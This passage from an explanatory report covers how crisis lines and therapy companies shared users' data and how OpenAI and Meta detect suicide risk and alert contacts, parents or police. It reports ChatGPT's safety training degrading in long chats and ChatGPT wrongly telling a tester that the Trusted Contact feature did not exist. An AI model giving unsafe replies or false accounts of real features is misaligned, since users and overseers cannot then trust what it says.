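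In *Response From Crisis Text Line*, Dena Trujillo (2025), the charity's chief executive, said that it had never made money from personally identifiable information and had gained nothing financially from sharing data with Loris. She also said that volunteers had always had to accept a policy that disclosed research use, and that a separate volunteer policy from 2021 only made this clearer. Reierson dates the first such policy to October 2022. Trujillo explained the end of the arrangement by saying that "the world of technology and data ethics evolved rapidly". But the charity had ruled out commercial use of its data in 2016, in stronger language than most of its later critics used.

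Eysenbach, the journal's editor, thought the charity's "cardinal mistake" may have been to promise never to share data commercially and then change course, assuming that people who accepted research would accept business use too. He cited research showing that people trust companies with their health data less than they trust academic researchers. He still considered the Loris dispute separate from the article, praised the committee's work as exemplary, and saw no grounds for a retraction.

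The timing argument is sound for the pilot, since researchers were using the data before Loris existed. It is weaker for a 2019 article that advised other organisations on how to earn the public's trust. Readers deciding whether to copy the charity's model would have wanted to know that it had since licensed the same kind of data to a company. Reierson was not satisfied by the replies and, according to *Data sharing ethics at Crisis Text Line* (2025), said of the academic authors that "by not calling Crisis Text Line out they fail the moment".

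### Deleting the data and deleting the models

In January 2022 Crisis Text Line said that it had asked Loris to delete the data it had received. Three years later Trujillo wrote more firmly that the charity had "required the return or deletion" of any data Loris had accessed. Neither statement includes confirmation from Loris or an independent check, so the public has only the charity's word that it made the demand.

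It is also unclear how much data Loris had to delete. The charity had said that it shared scrubbed datasets in "secure environments that we control". If Loris had worked only inside those environments, the charity could have closed Loris's account. The charity's request for deletion suggests that Loris held its own copies or extracts, though the request may have been a precaution.

Deleting data does not delete what software has learned from it. In the earlier example of Facebook's text model, the phrase "so much homework" had an invented weight of −3, which would stay the same even if Facebook deleted every post the model learned from. Similarly, if a Loris model had learned from crisis conversations which replies calm an upset person, deleting the transcripts would not change how it works. To remove the transcripts' influence, a company has to discard the model or retrain it without them.

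The charity's statement asked for the data to be deleted but did not mention models. VICE reported in February 2022 that there had been no comment on whether Loris would keep selling products already made with texters' data. Nobody seems to have answered that question since.

Loris probably kept the models for at least a while. Building them was the purpose of the agreement, the company had two years after its last access to use what it had learned, and it stayed in business after the sharing ended. It is much less certain that anything from the crisis conversations remains in its current software. By 2025 Loris was advertising models proven on more than half a billion customer interactions, and it may have replaced its early models long before then.

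### What became of Loris and the complaints

Contentsquare, a company that analyses how people use websites and apps, agreed to buy Loris in July 2025. In October, Contentsquare (2025) announced that it had completed the purchase and promoted Loris's "proprietary AI models" for detecting customers' feelings and intentions. It did not mention Crisis Text Line. Trujillo had written in January 2025 that the charity cut all ties with Loris in 2022, but she did not explain what had happened to the charity's shares in Loris.

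In March 2022 Carr asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to investigate how the charity obtained consent. The FTC does not appear to have announced any investigation or penalty, but it often keeps inquiries private, so it may have investigated without saying so. The law firm Lieff Cabraser used a page titled *Crisis Text Line* to look for texters who might have a claim, but no resulting lawsuit appears to be public.

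Reierson kept his petition, *Ask Crisis Text Line to Reform Its Data Ethics*, open after the sharing ended. He called the charity's concessions "a positive step, but not nearly enough" and wanted a public code of ethics for storing and using the conversations. Since 2023 a review board has overseen the charity's own research as well as that of outside academics. The charity has also published a list of texters' digital rights.

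Crisis Text Line has not restored its 2016 promise in the same form. Its privacy policy, last updated in April 2026, broadly permits sharing non-identifiable data, which would not rule out another licence like the one it gave Loris. According to the charity's *Your Digital Rights*, the right to delete applies to "identifiable" data, while its research database holds de-identified data. If Nora sent the word "DELETE" today, the charity would be committed to deleting the transcript linked to her phone number, but not a de-identified copy.

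## How else has data left crisis lines and therapy services?

Crisis Text Line's leaders chose to license its transcripts, but data about people seeking help has left other services in different ways, sometimes without the staff knowing. Crisis centres put advertising code on their websites that sent Facebook a notification when a visitor tapped the button to call for help. The therapy companies BetterHelp and Cerebral gave advertising platforms health information about millions of people after promising to keep it private. The British text line Shout opened its conversations to outside researchers, and the peer-support service Koko ran experiments on people in distress.

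### Tracking code on crisis-line websites

A tracking pixel is a short piece of code that a website's owner adds to a page so that another company can record what visitors do there. When someone opens the page, their browser runs the code, which sends the other company the page's address and usually an ID stored in the browser. The owner can also set the code to report clicks and form entries. Meta and Google provide this code for free because it supports their advertising businesses. An organisation that uses the Meta Pixel can show Facebook adverts to people who have visited its site. Meta's terms also let Meta use the data to choose what it shows people on its own services.

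*Suicide Hotlines Promise Anonymity* (2023), an investigation that the technology news site The Markup published with the health news site STAT, examined the websites of 186 local crisis centres in the 988 network. More than 30 had the Meta Pixel, which notified Facebook when someone viewed the home page. On many of these sites, it also reported taps on the buttons that placed a call.

Volunteers of America Western Washington's website had one of the more revealing set-ups. If Nora had tapped "call or text 988" there, her browser would have sent Facebook the button's text and a code that Facebook uses to match visitors to their accounts. If she had filled in the contact form, her browser would have sent Facebook her hashed first name, last name and email address.

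Hashing turns text into a random-looking string of characters, but the same email address always produces the same string, so Facebook can hash its own users' addresses and look for a match. The Markup noted that free online services can also unscramble such strings. Vibrant Emotional Health, which administers 988, replied that the data was encrypted. Encryption stops outsiders from reading data on its way to Meta, but it doesn't hide the data from Meta.

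The pixel could reveal to an advertising company that a particular person had tried to reach a crisis line at a particular minute, which few callers would expect. It did not send anything that callers said, and The Markup found no evidence that Facebook or any centre had tried to identify visitors.

Some centres did not know the code was there. The director of the Idaho Crisis and Suicide Hotline, Lee Flinn, had "never heard of Meta Pixel", and the United Way of Connecticut traced it to a plug-in. Others had added it deliberately, including the Crisis Center of Tampa Bay, to advertise jobs, and Volunteers of America Western Washington, for fundraising. An organisation can easily put such code on every page when it needs it on only one. Tampa Bay said it would restrict the pixel to its careers pages.

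Most of the 33 centres that The Markup contacted did not reply. In follow-up tests, four organisations appeared to have removed the code completely. After publication, Volunteers of America Western Washington and the Contra Costa Crisis Center in California said they had removed it too. Even Trans Lifeline, a critic of 988, had the pixel on its site and promised to remove it.

Meta said its policies forbid organisations to send it sensitive information and that it has a system to filter out any it detects. It did not say whether the system had caught the crisis-line data. Its policy also makes website owners responsible for what they send, which offers little protection when an owner doesn't know the code is there. Vibrant could have checked the sites itself, but it said it did not require centres to report on their marketing and advertising.

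### Therapy companies and their advertisers

Tracking code was even more common on telehealth websites. Six months before the crisis-line investigation, The Markup's *Out Of Control* (2022) reported that 49 of 50 such sites had shared health data through large technology companies' tracking tools. The FTC later brought cases against two mental health companies for data sharing that went well beyond a forgotten plug-in.

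BetterHelp matches customers with therapists for counselling by video, phone or text. New customers filled in a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had experienced depression or suicidal thoughts. The FTC's *BetterHelp, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2023) describes the company's privacy promises. BetterHelp told customers that their information would "stay private between you and your counselor". On some of its specialised services, including one for teenagers, it said it would never share, sell or disclose their email addresses. The site also displayed a seal attesting to compliance with the health privacy law HIPAA, although no government agency or other outside body had reviewed the company's practices.

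In March 2023 the FTC accused BetterHelp of giving email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo. Lesley Fair, writing for the FTC, said over 7 million people were affected. The FTC alleged that in 2017 BetterHelp uploaded the email addresses of all its current and former clients, nearly 2 million, so that Facebook could show them adverts asking them to refer their friends. It also alleged that, during another period, BetterHelp told Facebook that 1.5 million visitors and users had been in therapy before, based on their questionnaires.

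BetterHelp also used this information to find new customers. It gave Facebook the email addresses of people who had been in therapy, and Facebook showed BetterHelp's adverts to other users who resembled them. According to the FTC, this brought in tens of thousands of paying customers and millions of dollars. Facebook also learned something about the mental health of everyone on the list. BetterHelp had accepted the platforms' standard contracts, which did not stop the platforms from using the information for their own purposes. In its complaint, reproduced in Clym's *FTC Settles Charges For Use Of Sensitive Data For Advertising*, the FTC alleged that BetterHelp cut back the sharing only in December 2020, after journalists had exposed it and the FTC had begun to investigate.

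BetterHelp settled without admitting wrongdoing and called its advertising "industry-standard practice". The Markup's findings about telehealth sites support that description. The company still maintains that it has never shared members' names or clinical data from therapy sessions with advertisers, and that nobody has paid it for members' information. Both statements could be true without contradicting the FTC, whose case concerned BetterHelp's use of questionnaire answers and email addresses, which often identify people as surely as names do, to buy more effective advertising.

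Cerebral, an online mental health provider, shared more detailed records. In April 2024 the FTC announced charges that the company had used tracking tools to give LinkedIn, Snapchat, TikTok and others information about nearly 3.2 million people, including names, home addresses, medical and prescription histories, and insurance details. Cerebral had advertised "safe, secure, and discreet" care and had often said it would not share data for marketing without consent.

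Cerebral's security was poor in other ways too. It sent more than 6,000 patients promotional postcards, without envelopes, that showed their names and appeared to reveal their diagnosis and treatment. Patients who signed in to its website at the same time could sometimes see one another's medical files.

TechTarget reported that Cerebral had used tracking pixels from its launch in October 2019 until it reviewed its data sharing in 2023. The company then reported the disclosures to the federal health department. The Markup's *Cerebral to Pay $7 Million Fine and Limit Health Data Use* (2024) noted that Monument, an alcohol treatment service, had also reported a breach affecting more than 100,000 people. The FTC later banned Monument from giving health data to advertisers.

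The BetterHelp and Cerebral orders had much in common, but they handled money and deletion differently:

| | BetterHelp | Cerebral |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $7.8 million in partial refunds to customers | Nearly $5.1 million in partial refunds, plus $2 million of a $10 million penalty |
| Advertising | No sharing of health data for advertising, or of other personal data to target past visitors | No use or sharing of personal and health data for most advertising |
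| Other sharing | Express consent before sharing with certain outside companies | Consent generally needed |
| Deletion | BetterHelp must ask the companies that received data to delete it | Cerebral must delete most data it does not need for care, payment or operations, unless customers agree to its keeping it |
| Notice | A message to people who opened accounts before 2021 | A notice on its website |

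The FTC made the BetterHelp order final later in 2023. The order lasts 20 years and requires an independent assessor to check the company's privacy programme every two years. The payment comes to just over a dollar for each of the 7 million people whose information the FTC said BetterHelp had shared, though only paying customers could receive refunds.

Cerebral paid refunds for making subscriptions hard to cancel and for charging people while it delayed their requests, not for sharing data. For everything else it paid $2 million, because the FTC accepted that the company could not afford the full penalty. The settlement did not cover its former chief executive, Kyle Robertson. The FTC said the data sharing had begun under his direction.

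Customers cannot easily tell whether the platforms deleted the data they received. The FTC required BetterHelp to report who had received the data and to ask those recipients to delete it, but the order did not bind Facebook or Snapchat. As with Loris, deleting the records would not change any software already trained on them.

### Shout and its researchers

Shout, a free text line in the UK, shared its data for research, which is easier to defend than sharing it for advertising. The charity Mental Health Innovations runs the service on Crisis Text Line's software. *Royals’ mental health helpline exposed user conversations* (The New Daily, February 2022), published three weeks after the Loris arrangement became public, reported that Shout had given outside researchers access to more than 10.8 million messages. The messages came from 271,445 conversations between February 2018 and April 2020,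 and some texters were as young as 13.

The objection was that researchers had received "entire conversations", not just statistics about them. The figures work out to about 40 messages per conversation, easily enough to contain identifying details like those in Nora's message.

Shout says it shares only anonymised data, with carefully selected partners, to improve the service and understand what texters need. Some of the research served those aims. Ralton reported in *Can artificial intelligence improve mental health support services?* that scientists at Imperial College London used the conversations to develop software that monitors the quality of the support. Imperial College London's *Help is just a text away* examined, with help from a group of service users, how people reach Shout. Nobody appears to have shown that the shared conversations identified anyone.

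Until 6 November 2023, Shout's only legal justification for using texters' information was their consent, so a texter could reasonably ask when they had agreed to research. Shout now relies mainly on its own "legitimate interests" and, for sensitive information, on the public interest in confidential support. Texters can still object to how it uses their personal information, and can have it deleted by texting LOOFAH. Shout keeps identifiable records for up to seven years and data it considers anonymised indefinitely.

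Shout's privacy notice of June 2026 also describes a newer use of data, in which the charity trained an AI system on anonymised conversations to imitate a texter, so that responders can practise before they help real people. Crisis Text Line similarly built its training course from past conversations. Shout's notice also allows sharing for purposes beyond research, "to help improve people's lives across the UK". It mentions academic partners but does not limit sharing to them.

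When the Loris arrangement became public, Shout told the BBC that it had shared only thoroughly anonymised data with Crisis Text Line and that none had gone to Loris. The BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reports that the agreement between the two charities allowed Crisis Text Line to use the data only to provide and improve the software that Shout runs on. Crisis Text Line said that the Loris arrangement had not affected any UK users. Such an agreement would have barred a transfer to Loris, but Shout was relying on Crisis Text Line's assurance, and neither charity pointed to an independent check.

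### Koko's experiments

Koko lets people describe a problem anonymously and receive short, supportive replies from other users. It works through messaging apps and social networks, and has recruited research participants through them. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, tested whether a brief automated exchange could persuade Koko users in crisis to contact crisis services. Rob Morris co-founded Koko. According to Veeva's registry entry for the trial, *Brief Online Help-Seeking Barrier Reduction Intervention*, it had 39,450 participants, whom software and people together had identified as being in crisis from their posts.

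Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, reported a later trial that reached people through social media. In August and September 2022, software searched young adults' posts on platforms including Facebook, Discord and Tumblr for more than a thousand keywords. Without warning, it sent people who had used them to a Koko chatbot that asked what they were struggling with. The chatbot randomly gave some of those at risk a crisis line's number and others a one-minute exercise for making a safety plan, which also included a crisis line's details.

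The 374 participants had accepted a privacy policy and terms that allowed research use, but had not separately consented to a trial. Stony Brook University's ethics board decided that the university's researchers were not conducting human-subjects research, because Koko had recruited the participants and collected the data, and the researchers only analysed de-identified results. This division of work meant that participants lost protections they would probably have had if the university had recruited them.

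Ten minutes later, people who had done the exercise reported a larger drop in hopelessness than those given only the number, and were more than twice as likely to say they had used the help offered. The trial did not follow people beyond that point, so we can't tell from it whether anyone was safer the next day. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, condemned the trial as an experiment with an unproven method on people who might be suicidal. Morris replied that a fuller consent step would have driven many people away before they reached any help. His argument is somewhat persuasive because the comparison group still received what platforms normally offer. But the researchers could have told people in one sentence that they were comparing two kinds of help.

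Koko ran its best-known experiment that October. Users writing replies could ask GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, for a draft, which they could then edit, send or reject. About 4,000 people received help this way, through some 30,000 messages. Morris reported on Twitter in January 2023 that people rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those written by humans alone, and that response times halved. But "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work", he wrote. Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived people in distress.

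Morris told Gizmodo that readers had misunderstood him. He said that by "people" he had meant himself and his team, who found the messages "kind of sterile" and ended the test after a few days. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, he also said that Koko had explained the feature when users joined and had labelled each AI-assisted message as written with "Koko Bot". Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* quoted him denying that Koko had paired anyone with GPT-3 without their knowledge.

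If his account is right, recipients could see that a machine had helped, which answers the most serious accusation, but they still had not agreed to take part in a test. The model needed to know something about the problem to draft a reply, so Koko presumably sent users' descriptions of their troubles to OpenAI. Public discussion of the trial focused on whether users knew who was writing to them, and much less on where their own messages had gone.

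No ethics board reviewed the GPT-3 test, and Koko was not required to get a review. Morris argued that the test would have been exempt from the consent rules because he did not plan to publish the results. Without publication, other services could learn little from it. John Torous, the psychiatrist who had criticised Facebook's lack of data, told Gizmodo that failed experiments with mental health apps tend to go unpublished. Morris accepted that the industry should discuss whether such work needs outside review, and said Koko's clinical advisers would consider guidelines for its future tests.

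## How do AI assistants detect risk, and whom do they alert?

OpenAI and Meta both run software that scans conversations with their AI assistants for signs of suicide risk, and both have people read a flagged chat before alerting anyone. The alerts go mostly to family and friends. OpenAI can notify a teenager's parent or a person an adult user has chosen, and Meta can notify parents who supervise a teenager's account. Neither company appears to have started sending emergency services to adults because of suicidal chats, although Meta is building a way to do so. OpenAI reports users to the police when it believes they are about to harm someone else.

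### How many people discuss suicide with ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied that rate to the 900 million weekly users OpenAI cites, which gives about 1.35 million people a week.

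To make the estimate, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of such conversations, asked outside experts to review them, and used software to find matches in real conversations. Because these chats are so rare, small errors in the software change the result a lot. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the genuine cases.

Suppose the software wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 users who had shown no such signs. A third of the 0.15% flagged would be false positives, and the true share would be 0.10%, or 900,000 people. If the software also missed half of the people it should have found, the true share would be 0.20%, or 1.8 million. OpenAI published no error rates with its estimate and warned that the figure might change significantly as its methods improved.

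The 0.15% figure also leaves out people who only hint at suicide. Nora's message might not have counted, because it expresses suicidal thoughts but no clear plan. A second estimate, which includes hints, is that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This is a share of messages, not people, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

People can read only a small fraction of these conversations. Spending ten minutes on each of 1.35 million users would take reviewers 225,000 hours a week, the work of about 5,600 full-time employees. OpenAI describes its review team as small, so software has to filter out nearly all of these chats before human review.

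### How a chat differs from a public post

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked as a public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist had not known she was suicidal. Months later her friend looked through Rottenberg's laptop and found a nearly 1,800-page conversation with ChatGPT, which Rottenberg had been using as a therapist called Harry.

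People who read a suicidal post on Facebook can reply to it, report it or phone the person who wrote it, and Facebook's software used their worried comments as a signal of risk. Nobody else sees a conversation with an AI assistant, so the assistant's software can detect risk only from what the user says. If it misses the danger, there may be no friend who notices.

A conversation with an AI assistant can last for months. This gives the software much more to work with than a single post, but the warning signs may be far apart and each may look harmless by itself. Unlike a program that scores posts, an assistant can also ask questions. If a user wrote "I can't do another week of this", ChatGPT could ask what they meant.

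But the assistant's replies also affect what happens next. Laura Reiley, Rottenberg's mother, believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. ChatGPT did recommend 988 to Rottenberg, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a connection to a person trained to assess the risk, which chatbots do not provide.

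Privacy makes false alarms more costly as well, since people may tell a chatbot things precisely because nobody they know will find out.

### How ChatGPT picks up warning signs

ChatGPT has two kinds of safeguard. OpenAI trains the model itself to recognise suicidal intent, respond sympathetically and suggest a helpline, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the UK. Separate monitoring software looks for chats that may need a person's attention. Either safeguard can fail without the other, so a user may receive a kind and sensible reply in a chat that the monitoring software misses, or a poor reply in one that it detects.

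OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) described some of the weaknesses in ChatGPT's safeguards. The model's safety training could "degrade" as a conversation grew longer, so ChatGPT might suggest a helpline when someone first mentioned suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that broke the company's rules. The software that blocks harmful replies also sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. In September, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company began to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason for longer and, by its account, follow safety guidelines more consistently.

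In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 model responded as intended 91% of the time in an automated evaluation of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared 630 responses judged that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, an older model. Their judgements were uncertain, because they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health topics they graded.

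These figures come from OpenAI and measure the quality of ChatGPT's replies, not how often the monitoring software detects a person in danger. They also overstate how often replies go wrong in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty.

A bigger change came in May 2026, when OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a model trained for the task writes a short factual note about something worrying in a chat, and ChatGPT can use the note later if a serious safety concern arises.

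Suppose Nora typed her message on a Monday, and on Thursday she opens a new chat and asks for help with a letter giving her dog and her baking equipment to a friend. By itself, the request looks like it comes from somebody who is moving house. If ChatGPT had a note that she said on Monday that others would be better off if she were dead, it would have a reason to ask how she was before helping with the letter.

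In OpenAI's internal tests, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% in long single conversations. In tests that ran across several conversations, they improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time. The company did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

OpenAI also rated the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could lead ChatGPT to treat a user as suicidal because of something they never said. OpenAI said that it keeps the summaries for "a limited time" but did not say how long, and did not mention any way for users to read or correct them. It presented the summaries as a way to improve ChatGPT's replies, and it is unclear whether they also help to trigger alerts.

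### The rule on police and the exception for teenagers

Under rules OpenAI set in August 2025, the company might tell the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to other people. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police, "to respect people's privacy given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

There is a good case for that rule, because police visits can go badly, most alarms are false, and a person who fears a visit may say nothing. But the company may be the only one in a position to know that someone is at risk, as with Rottenberg, though no one can say whether a referral would have saved her.

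OpenAI had described the rule as its current practice, but within weeks it made an exception for teenagers. In September 2025 it said it would try to contact the parents of a user under 18 who had suicidal thoughts, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. It does not appear to have announced a similar change for adults. When it described its referrals again in April 2026, it mentioned police referrals only for harm to others.

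OpenAI introduced the alerts to parents at the end of September 2025. They work only if the parent and the teenager have linked their accounts. Either can send the invitation, and the other must accept. If the software detects possible self-harm, a small team reviews the situation. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. Parents can opt out of the alerts, and OpenAI tells them if the teenager unlinks the accounts.

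In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it would sometimes raise false alarms but argued that this was better than staying silent. It was still working out when to involve emergency services. According to MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death*, parents could expect an alert hours after the conversation that triggered it. That delay could matter very much in a crisis, though it may not if a teenager has been unhappy for weeks.

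OpenAI now also notifies parents when it bans a linked teenager's account over conversations about violence.

### How Trusted Contact works

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, gives adults a similar safeguard if they ask for it in advance. Suppose Nora had set it up in the spring, while the bakery was still open, and had chosen her friend Priya.

Nora opens ChatGPT's settings and enters Priya's email address and, if she likes, a phone number. She can name only one person, who must be an adult. Priya receives an invitation that explains the role and includes Nora's name and email address. If Priya doesn't accept within a week, the feature stays off and Nora can choose someone else.

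Months later, Nora types her message about the shop and her brother. If the monitoring software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT warns her that OpenAI may notify Priya. It also encourages her to contact Priya herself and suggests ways to start the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the company sends a conversation for human review under this feature only after the user has received the warning.

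Trained reviewers then read the conversation, and OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. If they agree that the situation may be serious, Priya gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app. It tells her that Nora discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern and asks her to check in. It does not quote the conversation.

The message comes with advice from OpenAI, which suggests in *Being someone's trusted contact* that Priya ask Nora plainly whether she is thinking of ending her life, and notes that research has found such questions do not increase suicidal thoughts. OpenAI tells Priya to call emergency services if she believes Nora is in immediate danger, and reassures her that she is not responsible for keeping Nora safe.

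This differs from Samaritans Radar in almost every way that Twitter users complained about. Nora chose who would receive the alert, she knows when one may be on its way, and a person reads her words before it is sent. If police come to her door, it will probably be because a friend tried to reach her and then thought it necessary.

The warning could also backfire. Nora can remove Priya in her settings at any time, so she could presumably do so after seeing the warning and before the reviewers finish. Letting people withdraw their consent makes it easy for someone determined to hide a crisis to do so. The warning may give others the push they needed to call a friend.

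The alert's lack of detail keeps Nora's words private, but it also means Priya receives much the same message whether Nora has a vague wish to be dead or a plan for that evening. Priya can ring her and find out, which OpenAI's reviewers can't do. If Priya is asleep or on a plane, Nora may not get a call. OpenAI warns users that the feature is not an emergency service.

### Finding the feature

Trusted Contact can help only people who have switched it on, and many users may never have heard of it. In September 2026 NPR tested how ChatGPT tells people about the feature. The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, already used ChatGPT but had never received a message about it, and neither had her editor or several other users they asked.

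Chatterjee's colleague Megan Lim then opened a new account. Nothing in the set-up process mentioned Trusted Contact. When Lim asked about it, the chatbot replied that she might be thinking of another app, and it acknowledged the feature only after Chatterjee insisted. The test involved only a handful of people, but new users seem to have little reason to look in the settings for a feature that even the chatbot did not recognise at first.

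OpenAI told NPR that adoption of the feature had been "good" but gave no numbers. It said that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who is typing about suicidal thoughts. That person, already in distress, then has to choose someone, send an invitation and wait for a reply. The feature did not work with ChatGPT's voice mode at the time, although the company was working on it. It is also unavailable on accounts that employers and universities provide.

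Suicide prevention specialists gave NPR mixed views. Wilcox thought OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to every user before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs the non-profit Now Matters Now, found it simple to set up but thought she might have struggled if she had been very upset. In her organisation's focus groups, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or survived attempts had asked for a similar way to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly.

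Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was less sure that the feature would reach people who had never told anyone. Many people who are seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden, as Nora does when she writes that everyone would be better off without her. Someone who believes that is unlikely to choose a friend for the role. A therapist can work through the belief with them and help them decide whom to choose, but Lockman doubted that a chatbot could do the same. She still saw the feature as another chance to connect people with human support.

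Whiteside's focus groups and Lockman's clinical experience involve different people, so both may be right. Trusted Contact seems best suited to people who have been through a crisis and can plan for the next one. People who confide only in the chatbot are the hardest to help in any other way and the least likely to sign up.

### What Meta does about chats with Meta AI

In July 2026 Meta began to alert parents when a teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. Like Instagram's search alerts, these alerts go only to supervising parents and began in the United States, the UK, Australia and Canada. Meta promised to extend them worldwide by the end of the year.

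Meta built a separate AI system that looks for clear references to self-harm, even subtle ones, in teenagers' chats, using signals it developed with experts and parents. A person reviews every flagged chat, and Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intention is ambiguous. The alert leaves out the teenager's exact words but includes expert advice on how to raise the subject, according to The Next Web (2026).

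Human review will therefore remove some obvious mistakes, such as flagging a question about a novel, but not the doubtful cases. Meta accepts some false alarms here, as it does with the search alerts. Larry Magid, who heads the online safety group ConnectSafely and had urged Meta to adopt the policy, said it struck the right balance between a teenager's privacy and a parent's need to know.

The worldwide extension would bring back the question that delayed Facebook's system in the EU: whether an employee who reads a person's words and decides if they need support is making a mental health assessment. Meta's reviewers do something very similar with flagged chats. Parental supervision may give Meta a stronger legal position than it had with adults' posts, but Meta did not discuss this in its July announcement.

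Meta also said it was building a way to contact emergency services when an adult's or teenager's conversation with Meta AI suggested an imminent risk of suicide. Meta has already made 19,000 referrals over public posts, and the new system would extend that practice to private chats. It would also go further than OpenAI's announced policy for adults.

Deschamps (2026), in *Meta to alert parents if their child discusses suicide with AI chatbot*, reported for The Canadian Press that Meta had launched tools to alert both parents and first responders in Canada. But in its own announcement, Meta described only the parent alerts as live. By early December 2026, the company does not appear to have announced that it had begun alerting first responders.

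Meta has also not explained how the new system would work. With public posts, its staff could sometimes use a live video or worried comments to judge the danger and locate the person, but a chat has no live video or comments. Meta has not said whether it would warn users beforehand, as OpenAI does with Trusted Contact, or whether its reviewers would question a user before calling for help.

### Threats to others and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

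OpenAI's rules on threats to other people changed around the time of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in early 2026. The case shows how much the threshold for telling the police matters, though it did not concern suicide-risk detection.

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Human reviewers looked at the account, and the company banned it for breaking its rules on violence. Employees urged the company to tell the police, according to MobileSyrup (2026). OpenAI decided not to because it had not found credible and imminent planning. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that the company contacted them after the shooting (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

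Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the company's new approach in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. A user may plan violence without discussing the target, means or timing with ChatGPT, so the absence of those details no longer rules out a referral. Mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary (2026) wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. She also disclosed that the perpetrator later used a second account, which the company found only after police released the person's name.

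The shooting may not have caused the change. O'Leary wrote in late February that OpenAI had begun to revise its criteria "several months ago", which would be before the attack. Global News asked exactly when the new criteria had taken effect, but OpenAI did not answer. After meeting Canadian ministers, the company did promise further changes, including a direct contact for the Canadian police.

OpenAI had defended its original decision by warning that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade their privacy. That concern is reasonable, since a lower threshold will send police to more people who were only venting or writing fiction. But violence threatens other people, who have no say in the matter and no way of knowing they are in danger. A referral for suicide risk sends police to the person it is meant to protect, so a lower threshold for violence does not by itself justify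 a lower one for self-harm.

OpenAI described the process in more detail in *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026). Its detection tools include classifiers, reasoning models and lists of blocked terms. Trained staff assess each flagged conversation together with the surrounding chat and the user's behaviour over time, and send the most worrying cases for further investigation using structured criteria. Users can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI did not describe a way to appeal against a referral to the police.

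OpenAI reported in October that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) noted that the company gave no breakdown of the figure. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the cases involved credible threats, or whether any concerned suicide. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

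The policies that the two companies had announced by early December 2026 come to this:

| Situation | Whom the company may alert | Human review first? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult at risk of suicide on ChatGPT, with a Trusted Contact | The chosen contact | Yes | Since May 2026 |
| Adult at risk of suicide on ChatGPT, without one | Nobody; ChatGPT suggests helplines | No alert to review | No change announced since August 2025 |
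| Teenager at risk on ChatGPT, with a linked parent | The parent, or possibly emergency services if the danger is imminent and the parent can't be reached | Yes | Parent alerts since September 2025 |
| ChatGPT user who may harm others | The police | Yes | Criteria widened by February 2026 |
| Teenager at risk on Meta AI, with a supervising parent | The parent | Yes | Since July 2026 |
| Anyone in imminent danger on Meta AI | Emergency services | Not stated | In development |

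### Do the alerts work?

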